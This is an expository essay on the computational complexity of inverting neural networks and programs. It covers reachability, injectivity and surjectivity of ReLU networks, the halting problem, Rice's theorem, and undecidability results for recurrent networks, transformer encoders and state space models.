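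*MixCon* proposes a defence against inversion and tests it on ordinary images. Li and colleagues attacked a small network that recognises handwritten digits, knowing its weights and the hidden vector for each image. They adjusted a guess step by step until its hidden vector resembled the one they had. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the recovered images averaged 0.64. When they trained the network with an extra penalty that pushes the hidden vectors of different images closer together, the average fell to 0.14, while accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.6 per cent. On photographs of house numbers, the penalty reduced similarity less, from 0.76 to 0.61. These results are evidence about only one attack, and the theorem gives no lower bound for either network, with or without the penalty.

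Approximation doesn't make verification easier either. Suppose an engineer wants to estimate a network's maximum output and would accept an estimate up to a thousand times too low. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks*, by Vincent Froese, Moritz Grillo and Martin Skutella, shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within this or any other fixed factor, even for networks with one hidden layer, unless P = NP. An estimate a such that a ≤ maximum ≤ 1000a is positive exactly when the maximum is positive. Computing it would therefore determine whether any input gives a positive output, which is an NP-complete problem.

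### Does every output have only one input?

One can also ask only whether the output determines the input. A function is *injective* if it never maps two different inputs to the same output. If a network is injective, its output contains enough information to identify the input, and the only obstacle to recovering it is the amount of computation required.

Consider a layer with two inputs and three units, all of whose outputs the observer sees:

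ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂), ReLU(−x₁).

The input (3, 1) gives (2, 1, 0). The two positive outputs reveal that x₁ − x₂ = 2 and x₂ = 1, so the input must have been (3, 1). But (−3, −1) and (−3, −2) both give (0, 0, 3). There, only the last unit is on, and it reveals x₁ but not x₂. The general rule for d inputs is that a layer is injective if and only if, in every region of inputs with a common activation pattern, the units that are on supply d independent equations. (Regions without any volume, such as the boundaries between other regions, don't count.)

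Froese and colleagues prove that deciding whether a ReLU network is injective is co-NP-complete, even for a single layer. Their reduction turns a directed graph, whose edges are arrows, into a layer. Each point i gets a number xᵢ, with the last point fixed at 0, and an arrow from i to j becomes a unit that computes ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ). The example above is the triangle 1 → 2 → 3 → 1. An arrow is active if it leads from a larger number to a smaller one, and its unit then outputs the difference between them. These differences determine all the numbers exactly when the active arrows connect all the points. The layer is therefore not injective if, for some ordering of the points, the active arrows don't connect them all, and Froese and colleagues show that deciding whether such an ordering exists is NP-hard.

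The difficulty comes from asking about all outputs at once. For one output of a single layer, linear programming can test whether a matching input is the only one. Proving that the layer is injective requires showing that no two inputs produce the same output, and there may be exponentially many regions to check.

With m units and d inputs, there are at most 2ᵐ activation patterns to check. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no algorithm can do fundamentally better in the hard cases, where m and d are both large, because any algorithm needs at least 2 to the power c(m + d) steps for some c > 0. For a single layer, Froese and colleagues give an algorithm whose running time is (d + 1)ᵈ times a polynomial in the size of the layer. The first factor is 9 for two inputs, 7,776 for five and about 26 billion for ten, regardless of the number of units. An earlier method had a factor of mᵈ, which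 is 10¹⁵ for five inputs and 1,000 units.

The algorithm searches for a region where the active units do not determine the input. At each step it uses linear programming to look for a point where every unit that could supply a new independent equation is off. If there is one, the layer isn't injective. Otherwise, every point in the search area has at least one of these units on, and by Helly's theorem, a result in geometry, this remains true for some set of just d + 1 of them. The algorithm tries each unit in that set in turn, restricting the search to the points where that unit is on. Each choice adds an independent equation, so after d choices the equations determine the input and that branch of the search ends.

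No one yet knows whether a similar algorithm exists for deeper networks. A stack of injective layers is always injective, but a network can also be injective when one of its later layers isn't, because that layer only needs to give different outputs for the different vectors that the earlier layers can produce. Language models require a different analysis because they take sequences of words, not arbitrary real numbers.

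### Does every output have at least one input?

A function is *surjective* if every possible output has at least one input. For a surjective network, the question of whether a suitable input exists is trivial, though finding one may not be. With a single output, there is a simple test for surjectivity: remove all the constants b from the network and ask whether it can then produce both a positive and a negative number. Without constants, multiplying the input by ten multiplies the output by ten, so one positive and one negative value are enough to reach every number. For example,

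y = 2|a − b| − |b − c| − 3|a − c|

gives 1 on (0, 1, 0) and −4 on (0, 0, 1). To obtain 7, one can use (0, 7, 0), and to obtain −8, (0, 0, 2).

The test is NP-complete, even for networks with one hidden layer. The formula above comes from a graph with weights 2, −1 and −3 on its edges. If we set some vertices to 1 and the others to 0, y is the total weight of the edges between the two groups. For graphs in general, deciding whether any division into groups has a positive total is NP-hard. Allowing fractional inputs does not make the test easier here. Froese and colleagues show that every input is a combination of such divisions with no negative coefficients, and that its output is the same combination of their totals, so if no division has a positive total, no input has a positive output.

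Having few inputs helps less with surjectivity than with injectivity. Froese and colleagues asked whether surjectivity with one hidden layer also has an algorithm whose exponential part depends only on the number of inputs. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* shows that, under standard assumptions, no such algorithm exists. It reduces the problem of finding k mutually connected vertices, one of each colour, to surjectivity, using a number of inputs proportional to k. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the running time must therefore include a factor of the network's size raised to a power that grows with the number of inputs. The complexity of surjectivity is unknown for networks with two or more outputs.

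### Does this output pin down its input?

Most observers need less than injectivity. They need to know only whether the particular output they have determines the input, at least roughly. Adrian Wurm formulates this question in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*. Given a network, a set of permitted inputs, a set of outputs and a distance δ, the problem is to decide whether all permitted inputs that the network maps into the output set lie within δ of one another.

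We return to the one-unit network ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), with inputs between 0 and 1, and measure the distance between two inputs by their largest coordinate difference. If the output is at least 0.9, both inputs are at least 0.9, so any two candidates lie within 0.1 of each other. If the output is 0, the candidates include (0, 0) and (1, 0), which are 1 apart. Wurm calls the problem "inversion resistance", although a yes answer means that the output reveals the input. The network resists inversion when the answer is no for small δ.

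Wurm proves that the problem is co-NP-complete. It is in co-NP because a "no" answer has short evidence. This evidence consists of the activation patterns of two distant inputs and the coordinate in which the inputs differ by more than δ. Linear programming can check that two such inputs exist. A more careful argument extends this to straight-line distance.

To prove hardness, Wurm starts with any instance of reachability and adds an input t, which can take any value from 0 to 1 and which the network ignores. He sets δ = ½, so the question is whether all candidates lie within ½ of one another. If some input x leads into the output set, so do (x, 0) and (x, 1), which are 1 apart, and the answer is no. If no input leads into the output set, there are no candidates, so the condition is vacuously true and the answer is yes. An algorithm for Wurm's problem would therefore decide whether the output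 set is unreachable, which is co-NP-hard.

An observer who holds a real output knows that its preimage isn't empty, because some input produced it. With that knowledge, the answer to every instance in this proof is no, so there is nothing left to compute. Wurm acknowledges this in a footnote and lists the case with a non-empty preimage as an open problem.

A different network appears to close this gap in the worst case, by making sure that one known input always fits. Let x₁ to xₙ range from −1 to 1 and s from 0 to 1, take any 3-SAT formula, and let F be the sum of its clause units, as in the original reduction. The output is the smaller of two quantities:

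A = s + (1 − x₁) + … + (1 − xₙ)

B = (1 − s) + F + (1 − |x₁|) + … + (1 − |xₙ|).

ReLU units can compute the smaller of A and B as A − ReLU(A − B). Neither A nor B is ever negative. A is 0 only if s is 0 and every x is 1, and B is 0 only if s is 1 and the x values make the formula true. Anyone who sees the output 0 therefore knows that the input (1, …, 1, 0) fits, but to learn whether a distant input also fits, they must determine whether the formula can be satisfied. This argument, which is not in Wurm's paper, leaves the question open for trained networks.

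Wurm notes that existing verification programs can already handle his question if they run two copies of the network side by side and require both outputs to fall in the same set. However, the answer doesn't take probability into account. A single far-off candidate input makes the answer no, even if nobody would ever submit it. If 999 of every 1,000 people who get a certain output entered nearly the same medical record, an observer can guess the record with great confidence, but the network still counts as resistant to inversion for that output.

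## What do the halting problem and Rice's theorem say about running a program backwards?

A ReLU network has only finitely many activation patterns to test, but a program can have infinitely many cases, because it can accept inputs of any length and repeat a step any number of times. No algorithm, however slow, can decide for every program whether some input leads to a given output. The proof starts from the halting problem.

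### The halting problem

If a program stops, running it for long enough will confirm that. But a program that is still running after a year may stop tomorrow or never. For example, a program could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop when it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates back to 1742, is that no such number exists. Nobody has proved or refuted it, so nobody knows whether the program stops.

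Suppose somebody claims to have an algorithm H that decides all such questions. Given any program p and input x, H always finishes, and it returns "yes" if p stops on x and "no" if it doesn't. A program is a piece of text, so it can be the input to another program, or even to itself, just as a word-counting program can count the words in its own code. With H as a component, one can write a program Q that takes any program p as its input and does the following:

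1. Use H to find out whether p stops when its input is its own text.
2. If H returns "yes", loop forever.
3. If H returns "no", stop.

Suppose Q runs on its own text. If H returns "yes", meaning that Q stops, then Q loops forever. If H returns "no", then Q stops. H is wrong in both cases, so it doesn't decide the halting problem. The argument doesn't depend on how H works, so a better design or a faster computer would not help.

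In a letter to *The Computer Journal*, Christopher Strachey (1965) gave a version of this proof in a few lines of code. He recalled that Alan Turing had given him a proof in a railway carriage in 1953, and that he had promptly forgotten the details. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) points out that Turing's 1936 paper doesn't contain the argument, or even the word "halt", though many textbooks credit the argument to that paper. Stephen Kleene published the familiar argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958.

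In *On Computable Numbers*, Turing (1936) asked whether a machine that is supposed to print 0s and 1s forever will do so or will print only finitely many digits. If a tester could always tell, one could build a machine that goes through all machines in numerical order, skips those that fail the test, and prints the nth digit of the nth machine that passes. Every machine that passes has an nth digit to copy, so the new machine should never get stuck and must pass the test itself. But when it reaches itself in the list, it has to compute a digit by first computing that same digit, so it gets stuck. This contradiction shows that no such tester can exist. A shorter proof would have the machine reverse each digit, but Turing worried that it might leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong".

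From this result, Turing proved that no machine can decide whether an arbitrary machine ever prints a 0. This is already a question about whether a certain output ever appears, and Hamkins and Nenu note that it is equivalent to the halting problem. They consider it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit for the halting result.

### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved that almost every other question about what programs compute is undecidable too. The function a program computes can be written as a table of inputs and outputs, with no entry for an input on which the program never stops. A property of programs is *semantic* if it depends only on this table, and *non-trivial* if at least one program has it and at least one doesn't. Rice's theorem is that for every non-trivial semantic property, no algorithm can decide from a program's code, for all programs, whether the program has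 the property.

| Property | Kind | Decidable? |
|---|---|---|
| The code contains the word "while" | syntactic | yes, by reading the code |
| The program stops on input 5 within 1,000 steps | about running time | yes, by running it |
| It returns 1 on some input | semantic | no |
| It returns the same output for two different inputs | semantic | no |
| It doubles every input | semantic | no |
| It computes a function that some program computes | semantic, but trivial | yes, since it is always true |

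The property with the 1,000-step limit isn't semantic, because a fast program and a slow one can have the same table. Some properties that Rice's theorem doesn't cover are also undecidable. For example, whether a program ever reaches the tenth line of its code isn't semantic, because adding a few useless lines can change the answer. But anyone who could always decide it could solve the halting problem by rewriting the program being tested so that its only "stop" command is on line ten.

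The proof of Rice's theorem is a reduction from the halting problem. Take any non-trivial semantic property S, and suppose that a program that loops forever on every input lacks S. (If it has S, use the property "not S" instead, since deciding one also decides the other.) Because S is non-trivial, some program B has it. To find out whether a program M stops on an input w, write a new program T that does the following on any input x:

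1. Run M on w and ignore the result.
2. Run B on x and return its output.

If M stops on w, T has the same table as B, so it has S. If M doesn't stop, T never gets to the second step, so its table is empty and it lacks S. An algorithm that decided S could therefore solve the halting problem by examining the text of T without running it. For instance, if S is "doubles every input", B can be a one-line program that returns 2x, and T doubles every input exactly when M stops on w.

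*On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) gives a shorter proof that uses self-reference directly. It relies on a theorem of Kleene's that lets one write a program with access to its own code. If an algorithm could decide S, one could write a program that applies this algorithm to its own code, then behaves like a program without S if the answer is yes, and like a program with S if it is no. The algorithm's answer about this program would be wrong in either case.

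### Is the output reachable?

The property "returns 1 on some input" is semantic and non-trivial, so Rice's theorem makes reachability undecidable for programs in general. The theorem also covers many other questions about inversion. The notes *Rice's Theorem* (1986) give examples such as whether a program's image (the set of outputs it can produce) or inverse image is empty, finite or infinite. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, stated the original result in terms of these output sets. The first class he examined consists of all sets that contain a given number k, and a program's output set belongs to that class exactly when the program can output k.

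One might suspect that inversion is undecidable only because some programs never finish when run forwards. A different construction shows that this isn't the reason. Given M and w, write a program P that takes a whole number t and returns

P(t) = 1 if M stops on w within t steps, and 0 otherwise.

P finishes on every input, because it only runs M for t steps and checks whether M has stopped. If M stops after 5 steps, P returns 0 for t = 0 to 4 and 1 for every larger t, so the preimage of 1 is {5, 6, 7, …}. If M never stops, the preimage of 1 is empty. An algorithm that could always decide whether some input gives 1 could therefore decide whether M stops on w, and no algorithm can do that for every M and w. For example, if M searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and stops when it finds one, P can return 1 exactly when the conjecture is false.

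Rice proved that his theorem still holds for programs that always stop. It even holds for *primitive recursive* functions, which a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start.

The undecidability doesn't come from missing information either. A slight change to P makes the function injective:

G(t) = 0 if M stops on w at exactly step t, and t + 1 otherwise.

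No two inputs give the same output, since M can stop at only one step at most and the other outputs all differ from one another. An output of 8, for example, can only have come from t = 7. Yet no algorithm can decide, for every M and w, whether an output of 0 is possible.

### Searching when an input exists

An observer who has a real output knows that some input produced it, and for programs in general this makes a big difference. If G output 0, the observer can try t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and is certain to reach the right input eventually.

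Trying inputs one after another can fail if some runs never finish. Suppose a program loops forever on input 0, returns 3 on input 1 after 50 steps, and returns 7 on input 2 after 20 steps. Someone looking for an input that gives 7 would get stuck on input 0. Running the inputs in parallel avoids this. Round 1 runs inputs 0 and 1 for one step each, round 2 runs inputs 0, 1 and 2 for two steps each, and round k runs inputs 0 to k for k steps each. Input 2 returns 7 in round 20. Even if every round restarts its runs from the beginning, the search takes at most 3,080 steps. In general, if input n gives the required output after s steps, the search succeeds no later than round N, where N is the larger of n and s, and takes at most N(N + 1)(N + 2)/3 steps.

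This method appears in John McCarthy's *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines* (1956), an early paper on artificial intelligence. (A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a finite table of rules and has unlimited memory.) McCarthy called an intellectual problem "well-defined" if there is a test for proposed solutions. Since a machine can carry out the test, solving such a problem means finding an input that makes the machine give a particular output. He noted that no machine can decide in every case whether such an input exists, but that the parallel search finds one if it does. If there is none, the search never ends. He compared the search's efficiency to that of looking for a proof by checking all possible English essays.

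We also cannot calculate in advance how long the search might take. Suppose an algorithm could use a program's code and a target output to calculate a number of steps within which the search must succeed if it succeeds at all. To find out whether M stops on w, we could calculate this number for P and the target 1, then run the search for that many steps. If the search found nothing, M would never stop on w. This would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists. McCarthy used essentially this argument to show that no computable function limits the length of the search.

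For programs in general, an algorithm can find an input whenever one exists, but no algorithm can decide whether one exists. The search has no computable time limit, so not having found an input yet doesn't show that there is none. A fast search on a ReLU network would have a time limit, and reaching it without finding an input would show that none exists. This is why knowing that an input exists doesn't make the search easier for ReLU networks in the worst case.

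The wait can be very long even for a short program. In 2024, an online collaboration proved that 47,176,870 steps is the longest a Turing machine with two symbols and five internal states can run before stopping, if it starts with an empty memory. One machine with two symbols and six states also stops, but only after more steps than a tower of powers containing fifteen tens (10 to the power 10 to the power 10, and so on). If M is that machine, P takes only a few lines of code and certainly returns 1 for some t, but the smallest such t is larger than the tower.

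Other search methods can do better than exhaustive search on particular problems. McCarthy considered programs that calculate promising guesses from the function and the target. He observed that any such method still finds every input that exists if a small share of the time goes to exhaustive search. But no method is fastest on every problem, since a machine that always outputs the same number is very quick whenever that number is right. He also saw it as a weakness of all these methods that a wrong guess gives no indication of how close it was.

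### What can finite runs confirm?

The parallel search can *confirm* that an output is reachable, meaning that it stops and answers "yes" for exactly the programs that can produce the output. On any other program, it runs forever. No algorithm can confirm in the same sense that an output is unreachable. If one could, running it alongside the parallel search would always produce an answer, and reachability would be decidable.

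Rice described a general method by which an algorithm can confirm properties of a program's outputs, using a list of finite sets of numbers. The algorithm runs the program on all inputs in parallel and answers "yes" as soon as the outputs include every number in one of the sets. The list for "can output 7" needs only the set {7}, and the list for "can output two consecutive numbers" contains {0, 1}, {1, 2}, {2, 3} and so on. Rice conjectured that this method works for every property of output sets that an algorithm can confirm.

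The Rice–Shapiro theorem gives the corresponding result for the functions that programs compute. If an algorithm can confirm a semantic property, a function has that property exactly when some finite part of the function has it. A finite part consists of finitely many of the function's input–output pairs, with no output for any other input. *The Rice-Shapiro theorem in Computable Topology* (2017) extends the theorem to other kinds of computable object and gives conditions under which it holds.

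The proof uses programs much like P and T. Suppose first that a computable function f has the property but none of its finite parts does. Write a program that, on input t, runs M on w for t steps, then loops forever if M has stopped and returns f(t) otherwise. If M never stops, this program computes f, which has the property. If M stops, the program computes only a finite part of f, which lacks it. An algorithm that confirmed the property would therefore confirm that M never stops. No algorithm can do this for every M, because running it alongside M, which confirms stopping, would solve the halting problem.

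Now suppose that a finite part of f has the property but f doesn't. We can write a program that immediately returns f's output for any input in the finite part, and for any other input runs M on w before computing f. If M never stops, the program computes only the finite part, so it has the property. If M stops, the program computes all of f, so it doesn't have the property. Again, confirming the property would confirm that M never stops.

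For example, no algorithm can confirm that a program stops on every input, because no finite part of its table covers every input. An algorithm also can't confirm that a program never returns 7, because another function could match any finite part of the program's table and return 7 on some other input. Informally, the theorem means that running a program on finitely many inputs is the only general way to learn about the function it computes.

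This reading needs a qualification for programs that are guaranteed to stop on every input. Hoyrup and Rojas (2014), in *On the information carried by programs about the objects they compute*, explain that having the code of such a program still doesn't make more properties decidable than running it does. But the code can make more properties confirmable, as Richard Friedberg showed in 1958. In a simplified version of his example, a function has the property if it always returns 0. It also has the property if its first non-zero output comes at an input n and some program with fewer characters than n has digits gives the same outputs for every input up to and including n.

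Suppose a program of 50 characters has returned 0 for every input below 10⁵⁰. It must have the property, because if a non-zero output comes later, the first one is at an input n with at least 51 digits, and the program is short enough for that n. Someone who sees only the outputs can't draw this conclusion, however many zeros they have seen, because the next output might be a number that no sufficiently short program returns. The program's length supplies the missing information. Hoyrup and Rojas prove that, quite generally, the only extra information an algorithm can exploit in the code is an upper limit on the length of the shortest program for the function.

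### What Rice's theorem leaves possible

The theorem rules out a single method that gives the right answer for every program, but reading the code of a particular program may still reveal a great deal. For example, the code of a program that returns 2x for a whole number x shows that it will never return 7, though no number of test runs would prove it. Rice wrote that "special methods for particular functions" would of course exist. Turing noted in a footnote that no general process can determine whether a machine prints digits forever, but that one can often show that all the machines of a certain kind do. He thought it possible that people could answer the question for any given number of machines, but only by finding an essentially new method from time to time.

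A checker can also avoid the theorem by sometimes answering "unknown". For instance, a checker could track only whether each number in a calculation is odd or even. Given a program that returns 4x + 2 for a whole number x, it would report that 7 is unreachable, because every output is even. For the target 8 it would answer "unknown", although 8 is unreachable too. More detailed checkers can answer more questions, but any checker that never gives a wrong answer must answer "unknown" for infinitely many combinations of program and target. If there were only finitely many, adding a table of the right answers would produce a checker that decides reachability, which the theorem rules out.

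Mathematical proof has a similar limit. A computer can list all the proofs from a given set of axioms and look for one that shows an output to be unreachable. If the axioms never prove a false statement of this kind, then some program has an unreachable output that the axioms don't prove unreachable. Otherwise, a computer could always determine whether an output is reachable by searching for a proof and for an input at the same time. Turing used the same reasoning about logical formulas. If every formula or its negation had a proof, a machine could decide which formulas are provable by listing the proofs.

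Finally, one can restrict the programs or their inputs. Inverting P is undecidable only because t has no upper limit. If t is at most a million, running P once with t set to a million decides whether 1 is reachable, for any M and w.

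## Does Rice's theorem apply to neural networks?

Rice's theorem applies to some kinds of neural network but not others. Its proof turns any machine M into a program that runs M for as long as M keeps going, so the theorem also applies to networks that can run any machine in this way. Some networks with loops can do this, but feedforward networks can't. For transformers, the networks behind most language models, the answer depends on how long their inputs may be and how precisely they compute.

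### Feedforward networks do a fixed amount of work

A feedforward network always finishes, but that alone doesn't make questions about it decidable. Programs for primitive recursive functions always finish too, yet no algorithm can decide, for all of them, whether the program ever returns 1. Unlike a feedforward network, which performs the same additions and multiplications on every input, these programs can work longer on larger inputs. For example, the program P(t) runs another program M for up to t steps, however large t is, and returns 1 if M stops in that time.

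A ReLU network can imitate P for one machine. Whether M stops after 5 steps or 5 million, a few units are enough to output 0 for inputs below that number and 1 for inputs at or above it. But building the network requires knowing that number, and no algorithm can compute it for every M. The proof of undecidability therefore cannot translate machines into feedforward networks.

For ReLU networks one can prove the opposite, that questions about what they compute are decidable, and not only reachability. The proof translates them into sentences about real numbers. These sentences may use addition, multiplication by fixed fractions, comparisons, "and", "or", "not", and the quantifiers "there is" and "for all". Bollig translates a network unit by unit. A unit with output y becomes

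z = b + a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ and ((z ≤ 0 and y = 0) or (z > 0 and y = z)).

For example, we can write the claim that the network ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) can output −2 as the sentence "there are x₁, x₂ and z such that z = x₁ + x₂ − 1 and ((z ≤ 0 and −2 = 0) or (z > 0 and −2 = z))". The sentence is false because −2 is neither 0 nor positive, so the network cannot output −2.

An algorithm can decide whether each sentence of this kind is true. Bollig's proof uses finite automata, machines with a fixed number of states that read a string one symbol at a time. Here the automata read real numbers written in binary, with infinitely many digits after the point, and stacked in rows with their points aligned. An automaton can check that the third row is the sum of the first two by reading one column at a time, because it only has to track whether the next column must supply a carry. Automata for longer statements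 are built from automata for shorter ones. For "and", the new automaton accepts the rows that both old ones accept, and for "not", it accepts the rows that the old one rejects. For "there is an x", the row for x is deleted, and the new automaton accepts the remaining rows if the old one would accept them with some choice of digits for x. After the last quantifier no rows remain, and the sentence is true if the final automaton accepts anything, which an algorithm can check from the automaton's diagram.

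### Counting quantifiers

A decidable problem can still take a lot of computation to solve. Eduardo Sontag proved in 1985 that the difficulty of deciding these sentences depends on how often the quantifiers switch between "there is" and "for all". Deciding sentences that use only "there is" is NP-complete, and deciding those that use only "for all" is co-NP-complete. Each switch moves the problem up one level in the *polynomial hierarchy*, a sequence of classes that starts with NP and co-NP. The second level contains problems of the form "is there an x such that for all y …?" (written Σ₂ᴾ) and "for all y, is there an x …?" (Π₂ᴾ).

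As *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* points out, this gives an upper limit for most questions about ReLU networks without any further proof. One only has to write the question down:

- Reachability: *there is* an input whose output is in the target set. This is in NP.
- Injectivity: *for all* pairs of different inputs, the outputs differ. This is in co-NP.
- Surjectivity: *for all* outputs *there is* an input that produces it. This is in Π₂ᴾ for any number of outputs.
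- Backdoors: *there is* a pattern that, *for all* inputs in some set, leads to the attacker's label when someone adds it to the input.

Wurm proves that the last question is Σ₂ᴾ-complete if the pattern's values come from a finite list. So no polynomial number of ordinary robustness checks can settle whether a network has such a backdoor unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which most complexity theorists doubt.

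Sontag's theorem covers unknown inputs but not unknown weights. With known weights, the product Wx multiplies each unknown by a fixed number. If the weights are unknown too, as when an engineer asks whether faulty memory could make a network unsafe, every unit multiplies two unknowns. Wurm proves that verification is then as hard as solving systems of polynomial equations and inequalities over the real numbers, even for networks without any ReLUs. It remains decidable, because Alfred Tarski found an algorithm for sentences with both addition and multiplication of real numbers. (For whole numbers no such algorithm exists, which follows from Kurt Gödel's work.)

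### Units with exponentials

Older networks often use the sigmoid function σ(x) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ), which maps every number to a value between 0 and 1, or the similar function tanh, whose values lie between −1 and 1. Both contain the exponential function, which Tarski's algorithm doesn't handle. Tarski asked whether sentences about real numbers remain decidable if they can include the exponential function, and the question has been open since the 1950s. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved in the 1990s that the answer is yes if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true.

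*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) proves that reachability is decidable for networks that can use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU units if and only if the answer to Tarski's question is yes. NLReLU is a less common function, defined as NLReLU(x) = ln(ReLU(x) + 1).

One half of the proof is a translation like the one for ReLU. The statement y = σ(x) becomes y(1 + eˣ) = eˣ, so an algorithm for Tarski's sentences could decide questions about the networks. The other half has to recover the exponential function and multiplication from the units. For x ≥ 1, ln x is simply NLReLU(x − 1). For x between 0 and 1,

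ln x = σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x),

where σ⁻¹ and tanh⁻¹ are the inverse functions. At x = 0.5 the three terms are 0, −1.0986 and 0.4055, which add up to −0.6931, or ln 0.5. No unit computes an inverse, but none needs to, because a question about whether suitable inputs exist can ask for a number a such that σ(a) = x. Once logarithms are available, so are exponentials, and the product of two positive unknowns a and b is the number whose logarithm is ln a + ln b.

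This half of the proof needs NLReLU, a requirement that Isac and colleagues hope to remove. For networks with only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh units, a positive answer to Tarski's question would still give an algorithm, but a negative answer would leave open whether one exists. The open problem concerns only exact answers. Isac and colleagues cite an earlier result that reachability is NP-complete for both sigmoid and ReLU networks if a small error in the output is allowed, so the open problem matters little to engineers who work with rounded numbers.

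### Networks with a loop

A *recurrent* network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a hidden vector h between steps. In the version that Bollig describes, each step computes

hₜ = ReLU(A·hₜ₋₁ + C·xₜ + b),

where xₜ is the current item and A, C and b never change. The network can run for any number of steps, so it has the loop that feedforward networks lack. To imitate any program, it also needs memory that can grow. In papers from the 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Sontag showed that a fixed number of units is enough if each can hold a number with as many digits as necessary.

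Their method stores a stack of bits in a single number q between 0 and 1. In base 4, q has a digit 1 for each 0 on the stack and a digit 3 for each 1, with the top of the stack first. Let clamp(z) be 0 for negative z, 1 for z above 1, and z itself in between, which two ReLU units can compute. Then:

- the top bit is clamp(4q − 2);
- removing the top bit r leaves 4q − 2r − 1;
- adding a bit r on top gives q/4 + (2r + 1)/4.

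The stack with 1 on top and 0 below it is encoded as 3/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125. Its top bit is clamp(1.25) = 1, and removing that bit leaves 3.25 − 3 = 0.25, which encodes the stack containing only a 0. Two stacks can serve as the memory of a Turing machine, one for everything to the left of its current position and one for everything to the right. Siegelmann and Sontag built a network of 886 units that can run any program supplied as part of its input.

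Rice's theorem applies in full to these networks. An algorithm can translate any program into such a network, so a method that decided some non-trivial property of what the networks compute would decide the same property for programs, which the theorem rules out. Even for the single network with 886 units, no algorithm can decide for every input whether the network eventually stops.

A recurrent network doesn't have to run forever for undecidability to arise. Suppose it takes exactly one step per input symbol and then gives its answer, so it always finishes. Bollig shows that no algorithm can decide, for all such networks, whether some input string leads to an output of exactly ½. The proof starts from a variant of Emil Post's correspondence problem. One has several kinds of tile, each with a string on top and another below, such as

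1/101, 10/00 and 011/11.

The problem is to decide whether copies of the tiles can be lined up so that the top and bottom rows match. For these tiles, the order first, third, second, third works, since both rows are 101110011. No algorithm can decide this for every set of tiles, because there is no way to compute from the tiles an upper limit on the length of the shortest solution.

In the reduction, the input symbols are the tiles, and the hidden vector holds the probability that a randomly moving machine is in each of its states. The machine accepts with probability ½ + (u − v)/2, where u and v are the two rows read as binary fractions. The output unit subtracts ½ from this probability and applies the sigmoid, so it outputs ½ exactly when the rows match. Deciding whether any input produces ½ is an inversion problem with known weights, and it is undecidable only because the input can have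 any length and the probabilities can have any number of digits.

With a fixed number of bits per unit, the network is a finite-state machine. A network of 100 units with 16 bits each has 2¹⁶⁰⁰ possible hidden vectors. If the same vector occurs twice while the network reads an accepted input, removing the symbols between the two occurrences leaves a shorter accepted input. The shortest accepted input therefore has at most 2¹⁶⁰⁰ symbols. This makes reachability decidable, since one could try every input up to that length, but the limit is a 482-digit number, so the search is impractical.

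### Checking a computation that someone else wrote down

A transformer reads a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token and its position into a vector and passes the vectors through several layers. In a step called *attention*, each layer computes scores between each position and every other position, then uses those scores to take a weighted average of the other positions' vectors. An encoder is a transformer that reads an entire text and returns one answer without writing any text. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether a given encoder accepts any input.

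An encoder with a fixed number of layers can check the record of a long computation, even though it can't carry out the computation itself. Sälzer and colleagues use square tiles with rules about which tiles may come directly after a given tile in its row and which may occupy the same column in the next row. The rules also fix the first and last tiles. The tiles must fill a triangle with one tile in the first row, two in the second, and so on. Each row can represent a Turing machine's memory at one moment, so a correct triangle can record a complete run. Deciding whether any correct triangle exists is as hard as the halting problem.

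The input to the encoder lists a proposed triangle row by row. Two layers work out the row and column of every tile. The encoder can then locate the tile in the same column of the next row by adding the current row number plus one to the current position. For example, counting rows, columns and positions from 0, the tile in row 2, column 1 is at position 4, and the tile in the same column of the next row is at position 4 + 3 = 7. Another layer compares neighbouring tiles, and the last layer accepts if there is no error at any position. The encoder accepts some input exactly when a correct triangle exists, so no algorithm can decide for every encoder whether it accepts some input.

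Sälzer and colleagues prove undecidability even for *logarithmic precision*, where the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the input length. For an input of a million tokens, the largest numbers in the construction are about half a trillion, which takes 39 bits. But their proof uses hardmax attention, which gives weight only to the positions with the highest score. They left open whether the result also holds for softmax, which ordinary transformers use and which gives every position some weight.

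*The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (Alsmann and Lange, 2025) proves similar results for an alternative architecture, the *state space model*. This model reads one symbol at a time like a recurrent network, but updates its hidden vector by a linear rule, hₜ = gate(xₜ)·hₜ₋₁ + inc(xₜ). A feedforward network then processes each hₜ and does all the non-linear computation. The proof uses Minsky machines, whose only memory is two counters. Their instructions can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1, or test whether it is zero, which is enough to imitate any program.

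Here too the input is a record of a run, written as a list of states and instructions. The linear rule adds up the +1s and −1s to get the counter values, and later layers check each step. If the record lists "add, add, subtract, test for zero" for the first counter, the running total is 1, 2, 1. The counter isn't zero at the test, so the model rejects the input. The model accepts some input exactly when the Minsky machine stops. Since a counter can't exceed the number of steps, logarithmic precision is again enough for undecidability.

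### Limits on length and precision

Limiting the length of the input makes both problems decidable, because one can then try every input. The difficulty depends on how the limit is written. Writing the limit n in *unary*, as n strokes, makes the question as long as the inputs it allows. Deciding whether a transformer encoder or a state space model accepts some input of at most n symbols is then NP-complete. In ordinary decimal notation, a limit of 1,000,000 takes only seven digits to write but allows inputs of a million symbols. With the limit written this way, the problem for encoders is complete for *NEXPTIME*, which resembles NP except that the evidence and the time to check it may be exponential in the size of the question.

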